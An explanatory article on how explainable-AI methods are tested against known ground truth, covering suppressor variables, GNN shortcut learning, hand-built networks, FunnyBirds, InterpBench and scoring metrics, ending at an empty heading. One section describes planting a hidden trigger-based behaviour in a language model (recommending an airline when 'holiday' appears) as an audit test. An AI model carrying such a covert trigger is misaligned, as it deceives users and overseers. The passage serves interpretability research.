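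This makes comparisons between architectures hard to interpret. Chaszczewicz describes a study by Longa and colleagues in which explainers worked well on some GNN architectures and failed on others. We cannot tell from agreement with the planted motif whether the explainers were unsuited to some architectures or the networks learned different rules from the same data.

Faber and colleagues built three synthetic benchmarks to avoid the five pitfalls, and Chaszczewicz reports that no explainer did well on all three. Avoiding these pitfalls does not rule out the mismatch, which can arise even when a model has learned its task perfectly.

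### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it helps a model remove noise from another feature. For example, if one microphone records speech and engine noise together and another records only the engine, subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the speech. The second recording is useful even though it contains no speech.

In the simplest version there are two features:

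*x1* = *z* + *n*
*x2* = *n*

Here *z* is the signal, *n* is the noise, and the label is the sign of *z*. Suppose *z* and *n* are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread. A model that uses only *x2* is right half the time, because *n* is independent of the label. A model that predicts the label from the sign of *x1* is right 75% of the time. A model that computes *x1* − *x2* recovers *z* exactly and is always right.

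For an input with *x1* = 3 and *x2* = 2, the model outputs 1 and so predicts a positive label. Changing *x2* to 4 while keeping *x1* fixed changes the output to −1 and flips the prediction. The model therefore uses *x2*, even though *x2* is independent of the true label.

Shapley values give *x2* some of the credit under either definition from the previous section. The interventional version gives 3 to *x1* and −2 to *x2*. The observational version uses the expected output given each set of known features. Given only *x1* = 3, the expected signal is half of *x1*, so the expected output is 1.5. Given only *x2*, the expected output stays at 0, and given both features it is 1. Adding *x2* after *x1* therefore lowers the expected output by 0.5, and adding it first changes nothing. The Shapley value of *x2* is the average of these two changes, −0.25.

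Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin argues that scores like these mislead users, who tend to assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. If *x1* and *x2* were measurements from two brain regions and the label were a disease, a doctor could take the score for *x2* as a sign that the disease affects the second region. The group therefore requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the label, and counts a highlighted suppressor as a false positive. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived what several popular explainers return in a two-feature problem of this kind and found that most give the suppressor a nonzero score.

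The group's XAI-TRIS benchmark applies the same standard to images. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built one linear and three nonlinear classification tasks in which small planted shapes determine the class, and tested many explainers on three kinds of neural network. Popular explainers often did no better than random scores or simple edge detectors, and gave importance to pixels statistically unrelated to the class. In a later position paper, *Explainable AI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* (2024), Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define the question an explanation is meant to answer before designing an explainer.

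The opposing view is that leaving out *x2* would hide something the user needs to know. If the second microphone breaks, the model's answers become unreliable, and a user who saw an explanation naming only *x1* would have no warning. This view is right about correctness in the sense used here, because the model depends on *x2*. Haufe's group is also right that an explanation including *x2* is a poor guide to the disease. An explainer cannot meet both standards with one score for *x2*, so a benchmark's designers have to choose between them. XAI-TRIS tests whether explanations identify features related to the label. An explainer may score low on it because it describes the model badly, or because it correctly shows how the model uses background pixels to cancel noise.

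The microphone example also shows that better training does not always make the two ground truths agree. The model with 75% accuracy uses only *x1*, the only feature associated with the label, but the perfect model has to use *x2* as well.

### The argument from near-perfect accuracy

A model could be almost always right without having learned the planted rule, if something else in the data can produce the same accuracy. Researchers who plant a rule usually reply that their model's accuracy shows it must have learned the rule, but this follows only if they can exclude such alternatives.

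If a trained model is more accurate than the best possible model without a planted feature, it must use that feature. A tester can make this argument for the XOR data and the balanced molecules from the previous section, where no model could be nearly perfect if it ignored any planted feature.

The assumption that a model uses the planted rule fails when another feature is enough to separate the classes. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three architectures on four synthetic datasets, and the best model of each architecture scored 100% on the training, validation and test data. Two of the architectures, GIN and GC, are ordinary layered graph neural networks. The third, GESN, applies one layer repeatedly and leaves most of its weights at their initial values. They found that the average number of connections per node, or average degree,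 is enough to separate the classes perfectly on three of the datasets.

In BA-2Motifs, a model can get every label right by measuring how dense the graph is, without recognising a house. Each graph has 25 nodes, but a house has six edges and a cycle has five, so the average degree is 2.08 in graphs with a house and 2 in graphs with a cycle.

Fontanesi and colleagues then wrote a second set of correct answers based on average degree, marking the highly connected nodes that raise the average. They scored the explanations against both sets. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every correct node ranks above every incorrect one. The table gives their results for GESN with the CAM explainer.

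| Dataset | Classes | Average degree in each class | Agreement with planted motif | Agreement with degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | No motif, or a grid | 1.87–1.93, or 2.20–2.40 | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| BA-2Motifs | Cycle, or house | 2.00, or 2.08 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house alone, or both | 2.06–2.30, or 2.34–2.50 | 0.696 | 1.0 |
| HouseColors | Blue house, or green house | 2.03–2.35 in both | 0.994 | Not applicable |

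On the first three datasets, GESN probably learned the degree rule and CAM correctly reported it. Someone who knew only the planted motifs would instead conclude that CAM explains GESN rather badly. On HouseColors, where average degree is useless, CAM's explanations of GESN match the planted answer almost perfectly.

The evidence about GIN and GC is less clear. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that these networks learned the planted motifs, and some results fit this well. With Integrated Gradients, GIN's agreement on BA-2Motifs is 1.0 for the motif and 0.412 for the degree rule. But Integrated Gradients also gives GIN perfect agreement with the degree rule on the other two datasets, where CAM gives 0.822 and 0.847. The researchers attribute this to using gradients on datasets whose node features are all identical. They may be right, but they use explainers to infer what the networks learned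 and then use that inference to judge the explainers. The ranges of average degree, which don't depend on any explainer, are enough to show that perfect accuracy does not prove that a network detects the motifs.

Müller and colleagues avoid this circularity because a person can read the decision trees directly. On both BA-2Motifs and Tree-Cycles, their networks reached perfect accuracy with rules that differ from the planted ones. The results show that training can produce such rules, but these networks are unusual, so an ordinary GNN may learn something else.

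The same mistake can occur with real data when researchers take the correct explanation from scientific knowledge. MUTAG is a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and several papers have treated the nitro group (NO₂) as the correct explanation. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so it cannot distinguish the classes. A simple rule that counts connections gets 89% of the labels right, about the same as the 88% that an ordinary GNN got in their experiments. Some of the confusion about the nitro group comes from papers that use a different dataset, Mutagenicity, but call it MUTAG.

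A tester can look for these alternatives before running any explainer. They can train simple models on summaries such as the number of edges or the average colour, and see whether any of them predicts the label. They can also remove the planted feature from the data and train again. If accuracy stays high, something else in the data is enough to predict the label. In BA-2Motifs, the designer could add one edge elsewhere in each graph with a cycle, so that both classes have the same average degree.

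#### Planted shapes on shared backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues rely on near-perfect accuracy on a more carefully designed dataset. They place one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty) on a background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, rotation and position are random. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that do not appear in the training images. The correct explanation for each image is the shape's pixels. Four networks reached around 99% test accuracy, so the researchers consider it reasonable to assume that the networks' decision regions match those pixels.

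The design supports part of this conclusion. The background is unrelated to the class, so a network that used only the background would be right about one time in six if the classes were equally common. A network with 99% accuracy must therefore be using the shape, so the problem with the cross on the X-rays cannot arise here.

A correct saliency map could include some background pixels, contrary to Domeniconi and colleagues' stronger claim that it is "definitely an error" for an explanation to include background. As the suppressor example shows, features unrelated to the label can still help a model interpret other features. Since the shapes have random colours, a network cannot recognise a triangle by its colour and has to detect its edges. An edge is a contrast between the pixels on either side, and one side is background. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, a network also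 needs information from inside the outline, where an empty circle shows the background.

Even with 99% accuracy, the network may not use every pixel of the shape. It might recognise a square by its corners. Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when a map is proportional to the recorded answer. If a network relied equally on half of a shape's pixels and ignored the rest, a correct map would score 0.71, while a map that wrongly marked the whole shape equally would score 1.

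How much this matters depends on how testers use the scores. Domeniconi and colleagues use them to choose between ways of evaluating explanations when no answer is known. They ran ten explainers and measured how closely each evaluation metric's scores followed the cosine similarities. The scores from their own metric, ARCC, followed them most closely. ARCC builds on a metric called ROAD, which replaces the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels with blends of their surroundings and compares the effects on the network's confidence. ARCC also includes how much of the image a map covers and how stable the map is. Average Drop, a widely used metric that masks the image with the map and measures the loss of confidence, did worst.

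They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, whose score depends partly on how much the network's output changes when a part of the bird is removed. This check relies less on the accuracy argument because it measures the network's response directly. Average Drop again did worst, so both datasets support that finding. ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well on FunnyBirds, so the evidence for ARCC's advantage over ROAD comes from the planted shapes. Part of that advantage could come from rewarding maps that fit the shape's outline, whether or not the network used the whole shape.

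## Building models whose reasoning is known

Testers can avoid a mismatch between the planted rule and the trained model by establishing the model ground truth directly. They can test explanations on a model simple enough to read, set a network's weights by hand, measure how a trained model responds when they remove part of the input, or train a model to follow a chosen algorithm. Each method has a drawback, usually less realism or less detail.

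### Explaining a transparent model

The simplest method is to run the explainer on a model that anyone can read. For example, a rule set might refuse a loan if the applicant has been bankrupt, or if she has missed more than three payments and owes more than £20,000. If a bankrupt applicant has no missed payments and no debt, the correct explanation for the refusal is the bankruptcy. Because this model wasn't trained, it cannot have learned a different rule.

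Riccardo Guidotti proposed tests of this kind in 2021, in *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth*. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe his models as rule-based classifiers that replace trained ones. They point out that such classifiers can test only explainers that work from inputs and outputs alone. Under the loan rules, for example, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when an applicant's debt crosses the limit and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. A gradient-based explainer would return zeros, however well it explains neural networks.

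Guidotti's work also covers formulas. In the version that Akhavan Rahnama describes, a program generates a polynomial that may include sines and cosines. For each input, it finds the nearest point where the model's answer changes and takes the formula's slopes there as the correct importances. Akhavan Rahnama classes this as a synthetic-data method and objects that a model trained on the data may not follow the formula. This mismatch can occur if the tester trains a new network on the generated classifier's labels, but not if the tester explains the classifier itself. According to *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, part of the documentation for the teex software library, Guidotti conceived the method to generate transparent classifiers, not datasets.

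Transparent models can also be trained on real data. A bank, for example, could fit a logistic regression to its own records. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Even when the weights are known, the correct explanation depends on how "importance" is defined. Some benchmarks use the weights themselves as the correct explanation of every prediction. Akhavan Rahnama objects that this gives every applicant the same explanation, and prefers the weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the two-feature loan model from the first section, missed payments rank first by weight, while debt ranks first by weight times value. The plain gradient therefore scores better against the first reference, and gradient times input scores better against the second.

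An explainer's scores also depend on the scale of the output. The products add up to the log odds, which the model then converts to a probability. A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a total of 2 to 88% and a total of 4 to 98%. If two features each add 2 to a total that starts at 0, they are equally important on the log-odds scale, but the first one added raises the probability by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10. An explainer applied to probabilities can therefore disagree with the reference and still describe the model correctly.

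Akhavan Rahnama considers this the only kind of test in which a bad score is clearly evidence against the explainer, because the reference comes from the same unaltered model. But people need explainers for models they cannot interpret, and success on a logistic regression doesn't show that an explainer will succeed on a neural network. The comparison especially favors LIME, which approximates every model with a linear one.

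### Setting a network's weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, kept the neural network but set its weights by hand, because a trained network may not use all the features planted in its data. One network they trained on images with planted objects at the centre and the edge reached 100% training accuracy while using only the objects at the edge.

Their main hand-built network looks at an image containing patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. To detect an orange with the values (255, 127, 0), the network needs a unit that outputs 1 when the green value is 127 and 0 for any other whole number. It can build one from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The expression

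above(*i*) = ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1)

equals 1 if the whole number *x* is greater than *i*, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting above(127) from above(126) therefore gives 1 only when *x* is 127. The network makes the same kind of check for red and blue, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again. The final value is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour.

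The correct explanation follows from this arithmetic. Each pixel of the winning colour adds one to its count, so all these pixels should receive the same positive score. Pixels of the competing colours should receive negative scores, because the last step turns the counts into probabilities that must add up to one. Background pixels should receive zero. The network is also larger than a toy model. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with about 1.2 million parameters in ResNet-8, a small conventional image network.

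Zhang and colleagues scored explainers on how much of their importance fell on the correct pixels and how many of those pixels they found, with a pass mark of 0.5 out of 1. Several results depended on settings that users often leave alone. Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with a reference image, failed when the reference was black, the usual default, but passed when it was dark grey, the actual background colour. LIME, which scores patches of pixels together, failed with one program for dividing the image into patches and passed with another. DeepSHAP, an explainer based on Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. On an ordinary photograph, nobody could have told whether the explainer, its reference image or the network caused a strange map.

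Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check the deletion and insertion tests. They added channels to the network that stay inactive for the expected colours but disturb the count when any other colour appears. This imitates a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar images. They then ranked the explainers by the known answer and by each test. With the disturbance switched on, the rank correlation with the correct ranking was only 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without it, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61, so unfamiliar images explain only part of the problem.

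This much control produces an odd network. The orange detector responds fully to a green value of 127 and not at all to 126 or 128, whereas a trained network would probably respond to a range of similar oranges. If the green value changes gradually, the detector's response is a narrow spike that peaks at 127. The slope is +1 on one side of the peak and −1 on the other, so the plain gradient score at the peak depends on a software convention. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

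### Removing parts and measuring the effect

A tester can also leave training unchanged and measure what the trained model does. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-drawn birds. Each bird has one of 4 beak designs, 3 eye designs, 4 foot designs, 9 tail designs and 6 wing designs. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 are the classes that a network must tell apart.

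Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same scene again without the beak. The tester runs the network on both pictures and calculates the importance of part *j* as

*g_j* = *f(x)* − *f(x* without part *j)*

If the model's score for the correct class is 10 for the whole bird, 4 without the beak and 9 without the tail, the beak's importance is 6 and the tail's is 1. To test a saliency map, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's scores inside each part, then calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the importance values.

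Ordinary deletion tests are flawed because an image with a part removed, such as a bird without a beak, is normally unfamiliar to the network. Hesse and colleagues therefore included birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fit three classes, for example, the training label gives each class equal probability. The network learns what incomplete birds look like and how uncertain to be about them, so a change in its output is more likely to reflect the missing part than the strangeness of the picture.

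This method works whether or not the network learned the rule the designer intended. If the network ignores tails, removing the tail will have no effect, and the reference will show that. The reference is coarser than the one in *AttributionLab*, however, because it does not show whether the network used the whole beak or only its tip. The method also requires a program that can redraw each input with a part missing, and no such program exists for most photographs.

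Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explainer. All of them ranked the parts poorly, though they tended to find the important areas. The explainers' relative performance also varied between networks, so results for one architecture may not apply to others. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the weak rankings could mean that the explainers are unreliable, or that a single score per part is too simple a description of the network. The second explanation would also be a problem for the reference, since it too gives one score per part. They acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes the model processes each part separately, which the real model may not do.

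### Why a reference needs a definition of importance

The smallest example of the difficulty is a model that computes *x1* OR *x2*, which is 1 if at least one of the two features is present. When both are present, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Both features therefore get an intervention score of 0, although the output depends only on them.

Shapley values give a different answer because they average each input's contribution over both orders of adding *x1* and *x2*. In either order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so the values are (½, ½).

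Both answers are valid. The intervention score measures how the output would change if one feature were removed and everything else stayed the same. The Shapley value divides the credit for the output among the features. An explainer that returns (½, ½) would match the Shapley values exactly but would look wrong when compared with the intervention scores.

In the OR model, removing single features gives *x1* a score of 0, the same as a feature that the model never uses. Shapley values, however, cannot distinguish OR from AND. With *x1* AND *x2*, removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so the intervention scores are (1, 1), but the Shapley values are again (½, ½).

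This kind of redundancy is likely in *FunnyBirds*. Its classes use only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a network can often identify a bird from fewer than five parts. In a separate test, Hesse and colleagues list every set of parts that is enough to identify the class and compare the explanation with the set it matches best. A tester could also draw each bird with every subset of its five parts. These 32 pictures per bird would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the parts and the effect of removing any pair.

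Akhavan Rahnama shows that the definition of ground truth matters even for a logistic regression with two features. The labels came from the formula 2*x0* − *x1*, plus some noise, and the trained model used both features. The slopes of the formula gave every input the same explanation, as did the model's weights. Multiplying the weights by the feature values gave explanations that varied by input. Replacing a feature with its average and recording the change in the output gave the second feature no importance for most inputs, even though the model relied on it. A benchmark that reports "agreement with the ground truth" therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

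### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the *FunnyBirds* method to other kinds of data. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. Some classes had differed only in colour and became identical, so they removed the duplicates and kept 47 of the 50 classes. They removed a part by setting its pixels to the background value.

For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from each point on it to a fixed centre. This turns a bird into a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers, in which a wing appears as a stretch of high values. They then removed the wing, traced the new outline and ran the model on the new sequence. Keeping the centre fixed makes the distances comparable. It is also meant to make each position refer to the same place on the bird in both sequences, but removing a wing can change the length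 of the outline, which may move the points after the wing to earlier or later positions.

The time-series model had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of only 0.63 out of 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, because they measure importance from the model's own responses. A weak model can invalidate tests that rely on planted answers instead.

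The tables use the three-feature sine formula from the section on synthetic data. Each feature can take only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. To intervene on a feature, the tester lowers it by one step and records the change in the network's output:

*g_j* = *f(x)* − *f(x* with *x_j* lowered by 0.01*)*

The altered row is nearly always another ordinary row. The researchers generated about four million rows from 1,030,301 possible combinations of values, so the network had probably seen most of the altered rows in training. The network reached an F1 score of 0.98.

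The table below gives each explainer's average similarity to the reference. Similarity is the summed overlap between the two explanations, with each expressed as shares of a total, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Explainer | What it compares the row with | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points immediately next to it | 0.980 |
| LORE | Generated rows in its neighbourhood | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | A row of zeros | 0.642 |
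| DeepLIFT | A row of zeros | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with some features set to zero | 0.601 |
| LIME | Copies with some features set to zero | 0.560 |

#### Whether Gradient wins by construction

The ranking follows the middle column closely because of how the reference is defined. For a smooth model, lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient. The factor of 0.01 is the same for every feature, so it cancels when the scores are converted to shares, leaving almost the same quantity that Gradient computes.

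One row shows how much this matters. Suppose *x1* = 1, *x2* = 0.2 and *x3* = 0.2, and we apply the explainers to the sum in the formula instead of the network's output. The sum is 0.5 + 0.077 + 0.039 = 0.616, just above the threshold of 0.6. When the baseline is a row of zeros, *x1* accounts for 81% of the sum. But the sine curve is flat at *x1* = 1, so lowering *x1* by one step has almost no effect, and *x1* gets only 1% of the importance in the reference.

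| | *x1* | *x2* | *x3* | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (one step down) | 1% | 66% | 33% | 1 |
| Gradient | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.99 |
| Contribution compared with zero | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.20 |
| Equal shares for every feature | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

An explainer that perfectly calculated each feature's contribution relative to zero would score 0.20 on this row. One that ignored the model and gave every feature a third would score 0.67. LIME's average of 0.560 is therefore poor evidence that LIME misdescribes the network. Much of the gap could arise because LIME measures the effect of setting features to zero, while the reference measures the effect of changing them very slightly.

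Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list as an advantage that their method needs no external baseline value. But a row one step lower is still a baseline, and it favours explainers that measure small changes, just as replacing features with zero favours Integrated Gradients. The results on the other data fit this reading. On the silhouettes, where the reference comes from removing whole parts, Gradient's similarity is no higher than that of Integrated Gradients (0.378 against 0.380). On time series, RISE has the best result (0.522), and it masks random stretches of the input, which resembles removing a part.

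Gradient's score still confirms that this network's gradients, which could have been noisy, predict the effect of a small but real step very well. To find out which explainer is best at its own task, a tester would need a second reference that sets each feature to zero and a third based on exact Shapley values. With three features, neither would take much computation.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

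All the references so far assign importance to parts of the input, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which internal steps a network carries out. They mostly study transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and small networks called MLPs, which process the information at each position. A circuit is the set of these components and their connections that carries out a particular task. To test a program that searches for circuits, researchers need transformers whose circuits they already know.

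Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, makes such transformers without training. A researcher writes a short program in a language called RASP, for example one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", and Tracr converts it to weights. The circuit is known by construction. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the resulting weights and activations are zero. In trained networks, several features often share the same components, which never happens in a Tracr model.

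*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. Eighty-five follow programs compiled with Tracr. The other completes sentences that name two people, one of them twice, and follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. In this version, one component finds the repeated name, a second passes it on, and a third makes every other name more likely.

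The training method swaps internal values between two runs. For example, a program might first calculate *s* = *a* + *b* and then output *s* + *c*. For the input (1, 2, 3), *s* is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 0), *s* is 9. If we run the program on the first input but replace *s* with its value from the second, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Gupta and colleagues assign a component of the transformer to *s* and make the same swap there. Training penalises the transformer unless its output is also 12, so the component has to carry the value of *s*.

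This existing method, called interchange intervention training, doesn't prevent components outside the supposed circuit from also affecting the answer, in which case the circuit is only part of the real one. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap the values of components outside the circuit. In the example, the output should stay at 6. They trained the 16 main models until both checks succeeded on every validation example. Components outside the circuit often affected the output in models trained without the second penalty, but had little effect in models trained with it.

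The ground truth is not perfect. Components outside the circuit can contribute a constant amount, because swapping values between two runs would not reveal it. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced each component's values with their average, but some outside it also mattered when they used zero instead. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider replacement with zero unreliable.

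Gupta and colleagues then compared programs that search for circuits. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while Subnetwork Probing learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison showed no clear difference between the two, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, which could not give a clear result because they may be incomplete. On the 16 main models, ACDC did better (*p* ≈ 0.0004). If we picked one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and a method that uses integrated gradients. They conclude that these two are equally good, but with 16 models a real difference could easily go undetected.

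### Language models with a planted behaviour

The *InterpBench* models are tiny, and each performs only one task. To have a known answer in a full-sized language model, a tester can plant a behaviour instead of an algorithm. For example, they could train a model to recommend a certain airline whenever a user mentions a holiday, then give the model to investigators who know only that it has a hidden behaviour. The investigators succeed if they identify both the airline and the trigger.

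The tester can check the planted behaviour before the investigation begins by changing the input. If the model recommends the airline in 95 of 100 conversations about holidays, and in none after the tester replaces the word "holiday" with "meeting", then the word "holiday" affects the output. Comparing the model with a copy from before the extra training would show whether the behaviour was new.

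This ground truth covers only what the model does. The tester doesn't know which attention heads recognise the holiday or choose the airline, and so can use it to judge a description of the behaviour but not a proposed circuit. Unexpected claims are also hard to score. If an investigator reports that the model favours expensive hotels, the claim may be wrong, or the extra training may have produced a second, unintended habit. The tester has to check each such claim with new prompts before marking it as an error.

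A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one a model learns in ordinary training. A few thousand examples about one airline could leave a concentrated trace in the weights, while a bias learned from millions of web pages could be spread much more widely. Mixing the examples into a large amount of ordinary training data would make the test more realistic but would require more compute.

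### Whether built models resemble trained ones

The common objection to hand-built and specially trained models is that explainers may behave differently on the networks people actually use. Zhang and colleagues reply that they are looking for failures. If an explainer is supposed to work on every network of a certain type, failing on one of them refutes that claim, while passing the test doesn't prove that the explainer works in general. Gupta and colleagues argue similarly that a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny transformer will not give faithful results in a large language model.

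This reply is weaker than it looks, because a built model can be harder to explain in some respects than a trained one. One of the gradient-based methods that Gupta and colleagues tested did badly on *InterpBench*. When they inspected the models, they found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until both checks succeeded every time. If so, the method failed because of how they built the test, and it might do better on an ordinary transformer. The narrow spikes in the colour detector could cause similar trouble. A failure on a built model shows that an explainer doesn't work on every network, but most users only need one that works on networks like theirs.

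Gupta and colleagues also measured how closely the constructed models resemble ordinary ones. They trained ordinary transformers on some of the same tasks and ran ACDC on these, the *InterpBench* models and the Tracr models. They then switched off the components that ACDC rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy at different settings. In the 11 cases they compared, the *InterpBench* results were closer to the ordinary models' results than the Tracr results were. In the task whose weights they plotted, the *InterpBench* weights were also distributed much more like the ordinary model's. This supports using *InterpBench* instead of Tracr to test circuit searches. It is weaker support for applying the results to language models, since the ordinary transformers were just as small and also did one task each.

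Measuring by intervention avoids part of the objection, because the network in *FunnyBirds* learns its own way of recognising birds. The birds are still artificial, though, and so is training on birds with missing parts. This training may teach the network to rely on more parts than it otherwise would. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures and found that they made little difference to the analysis, because the networks learned to ignore them. They still recommend using their dataset alongside tests on natural images.

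## Scoring an explanation against the known answer

Once testers have a reference, they need a formula to score each explanation against it. Several formulas are common, and they can rank the same two explainers in opposite orders.

Suppose a model relies equally on the first two of its five features, so the correct shares of importance are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Explainer A returns (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01), and explainer B returns (0.40, 0.25, 0.30, 0.03, 0.02). A ranks both relevant features above the rest but gives nearly all the importance to one of them. B divides the importance more evenly between the two but ranks an irrelevant feature second.

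### Scores based on selection and order

The simplest scores take the *k* features that the explainer ranks highest and count how many are relevant:

precision = (relevant features among the top *k*) / *k*

recall = (relevant features among the top *k*) / (all relevant features)

With *k* = 2, A's precision is 1 and B's is 0.5. Recall is the same as precision here because *k* equals the number of relevant features. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) both set *k* this way for each image. Precision and recall don't depend on the order of the features within the top *k*, the size of their scores or anything below the cut-off.

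The Jaccard index combines the two kinds of error. It divides the number of features that are in both the explanation and the truth by the number that are in at least one of them:

Jaccard = (correctly selected) / (correctly selected + wrongly selected + missed)

For the top two features, A scores 1. B selects one relevant feature, selects one irrelevant feature and misses one, so it scores 1/3.

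Some inputs have several valid explanations. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, introduced the GraphXAI software library, which keeps the best match over all valid answers, as in the earlier test on molecules with two benzene rings:

accuracy = the largest Jaccard index between the explanation and any valid answer

Suppose the two rings are separate and have six atoms each. If an explainer highlights the whole first ring, its Jaccard index is 1 against that ring and 0.5 against both rings together, so it scores 1. If it highlights three atoms in each ring, its index is 3/9 against either ring and 6/12 against both, so it scores 0.5 if the tester lists "both rings" as a valid answer and 0.33 otherwise. The rule also makes a lucky guess more likely. Someone who picks two of seven features at random finds a single correct pair one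 time in 21, but one of two correct pairs twice as often.

The area under the ROC curve removes the need to choose *k*. The tester lowers a threshold through all the scores and plots the share of relevant features above it against the share of irrelevant ones. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Of the 2 × 3 = 6 such pairs in the example, A orders all six correctly and scores 1, while B orders five correctly and scores 0.83. Ying and colleagues set up their GNNExplainer test this way, with the motif's edges as the relevant features.

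*How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) shows that ROC area, which depends only on order, cannot distinguish two maps with the same ranking but very different strengths. ROC area can also be high when the top-ranked items are all wrong. Suppose a graph has 6 motif edges and 294 others, and an explainer ranks 6 wrong edges first and the 6 motif edges next. Each motif edge still outranks 288 of the 294 others, so the ROC area is 0.98, although precision among the top six is zero.

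### Scores based on the amount of importance

Mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on relevant features:

mass accuracy = (sum of scores on relevant features) / (sum of all scores)

A gets 0.94 and B gets 0.65. The score does not depend on how the explainer divides importance among the relevant features, so an explanation of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) would get the maximum of 1. This is an advantage when the reference is only an outline, as with the pasted dog, because a map that highlights only the ears still scores 1. Clark and colleagues use mass accuracy for this reason.

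The similarity score compares the amounts feature by feature. With the explainer's scores *e* and the correct scores *g* both scaled to add up to 1, it is

similarity = sum over features of min(*e_j*, *g_j*)

A scores 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54, because importance above the correct amount adds nothing to the score. B scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The score does not depend on where the misplaced importance falls.

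Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the explainer's shares approximate the correct ones, and lower is better:

KL = sum over features of *g_j* × ln(*g_j* / *e_j*)

A gets 0.97 and B gets 0.46. Features with a correct score of zero add nothing to the sum, so misplaced importance raises the divergence only by reducing the importance given to relevant features. Leaving out a relevant feature raises it much more. If *e_j* is zero where *g_j* is positive, the result is infinite, so testers add a small constant to the denominator. The size of this constant strongly affects the result. The explanation (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gets a KL divergence of about 17 with the constant of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ used in the MIT Saliency Benchmark, and about 1.6 with a constant of 0.01.

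The table adds an uninformative explainer that gives every feature the same score, with ties broken at random where the formula needs a selection.

| Score | A | B | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 on average |
| Jaccard, top 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 on average |
| ROC area | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Similarity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
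| KL (lower is better) | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

A is better on the first four scores and B on the last two. On KL, A does worse than the uninformative explainer. A is the better choice for finding out which features the model used, while B is closer on how much each feature contributed. Judging the size of contributions makes sense only if the reference contains trustworthy amounts, which a planted mask does not.

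All of these formulas penalize highlighting a pixel just outside the correct region as much as highlighting one in the far corner of the image. Clark and colleagues therefore also use the earth mover's distance, the least total movement (importance multiplied by distance) needed to turn the explainer's map into the correct one. They divide it by the greatest distance between two pixels and subtract the result from 1. On their 64 × 64 images, this greatest distance is about 89 pixels, so a map with all its importance 9 pixels away from where it should be scores 0.90, although its mass accuracy is zero.

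### The same conflict on bird silhouettes

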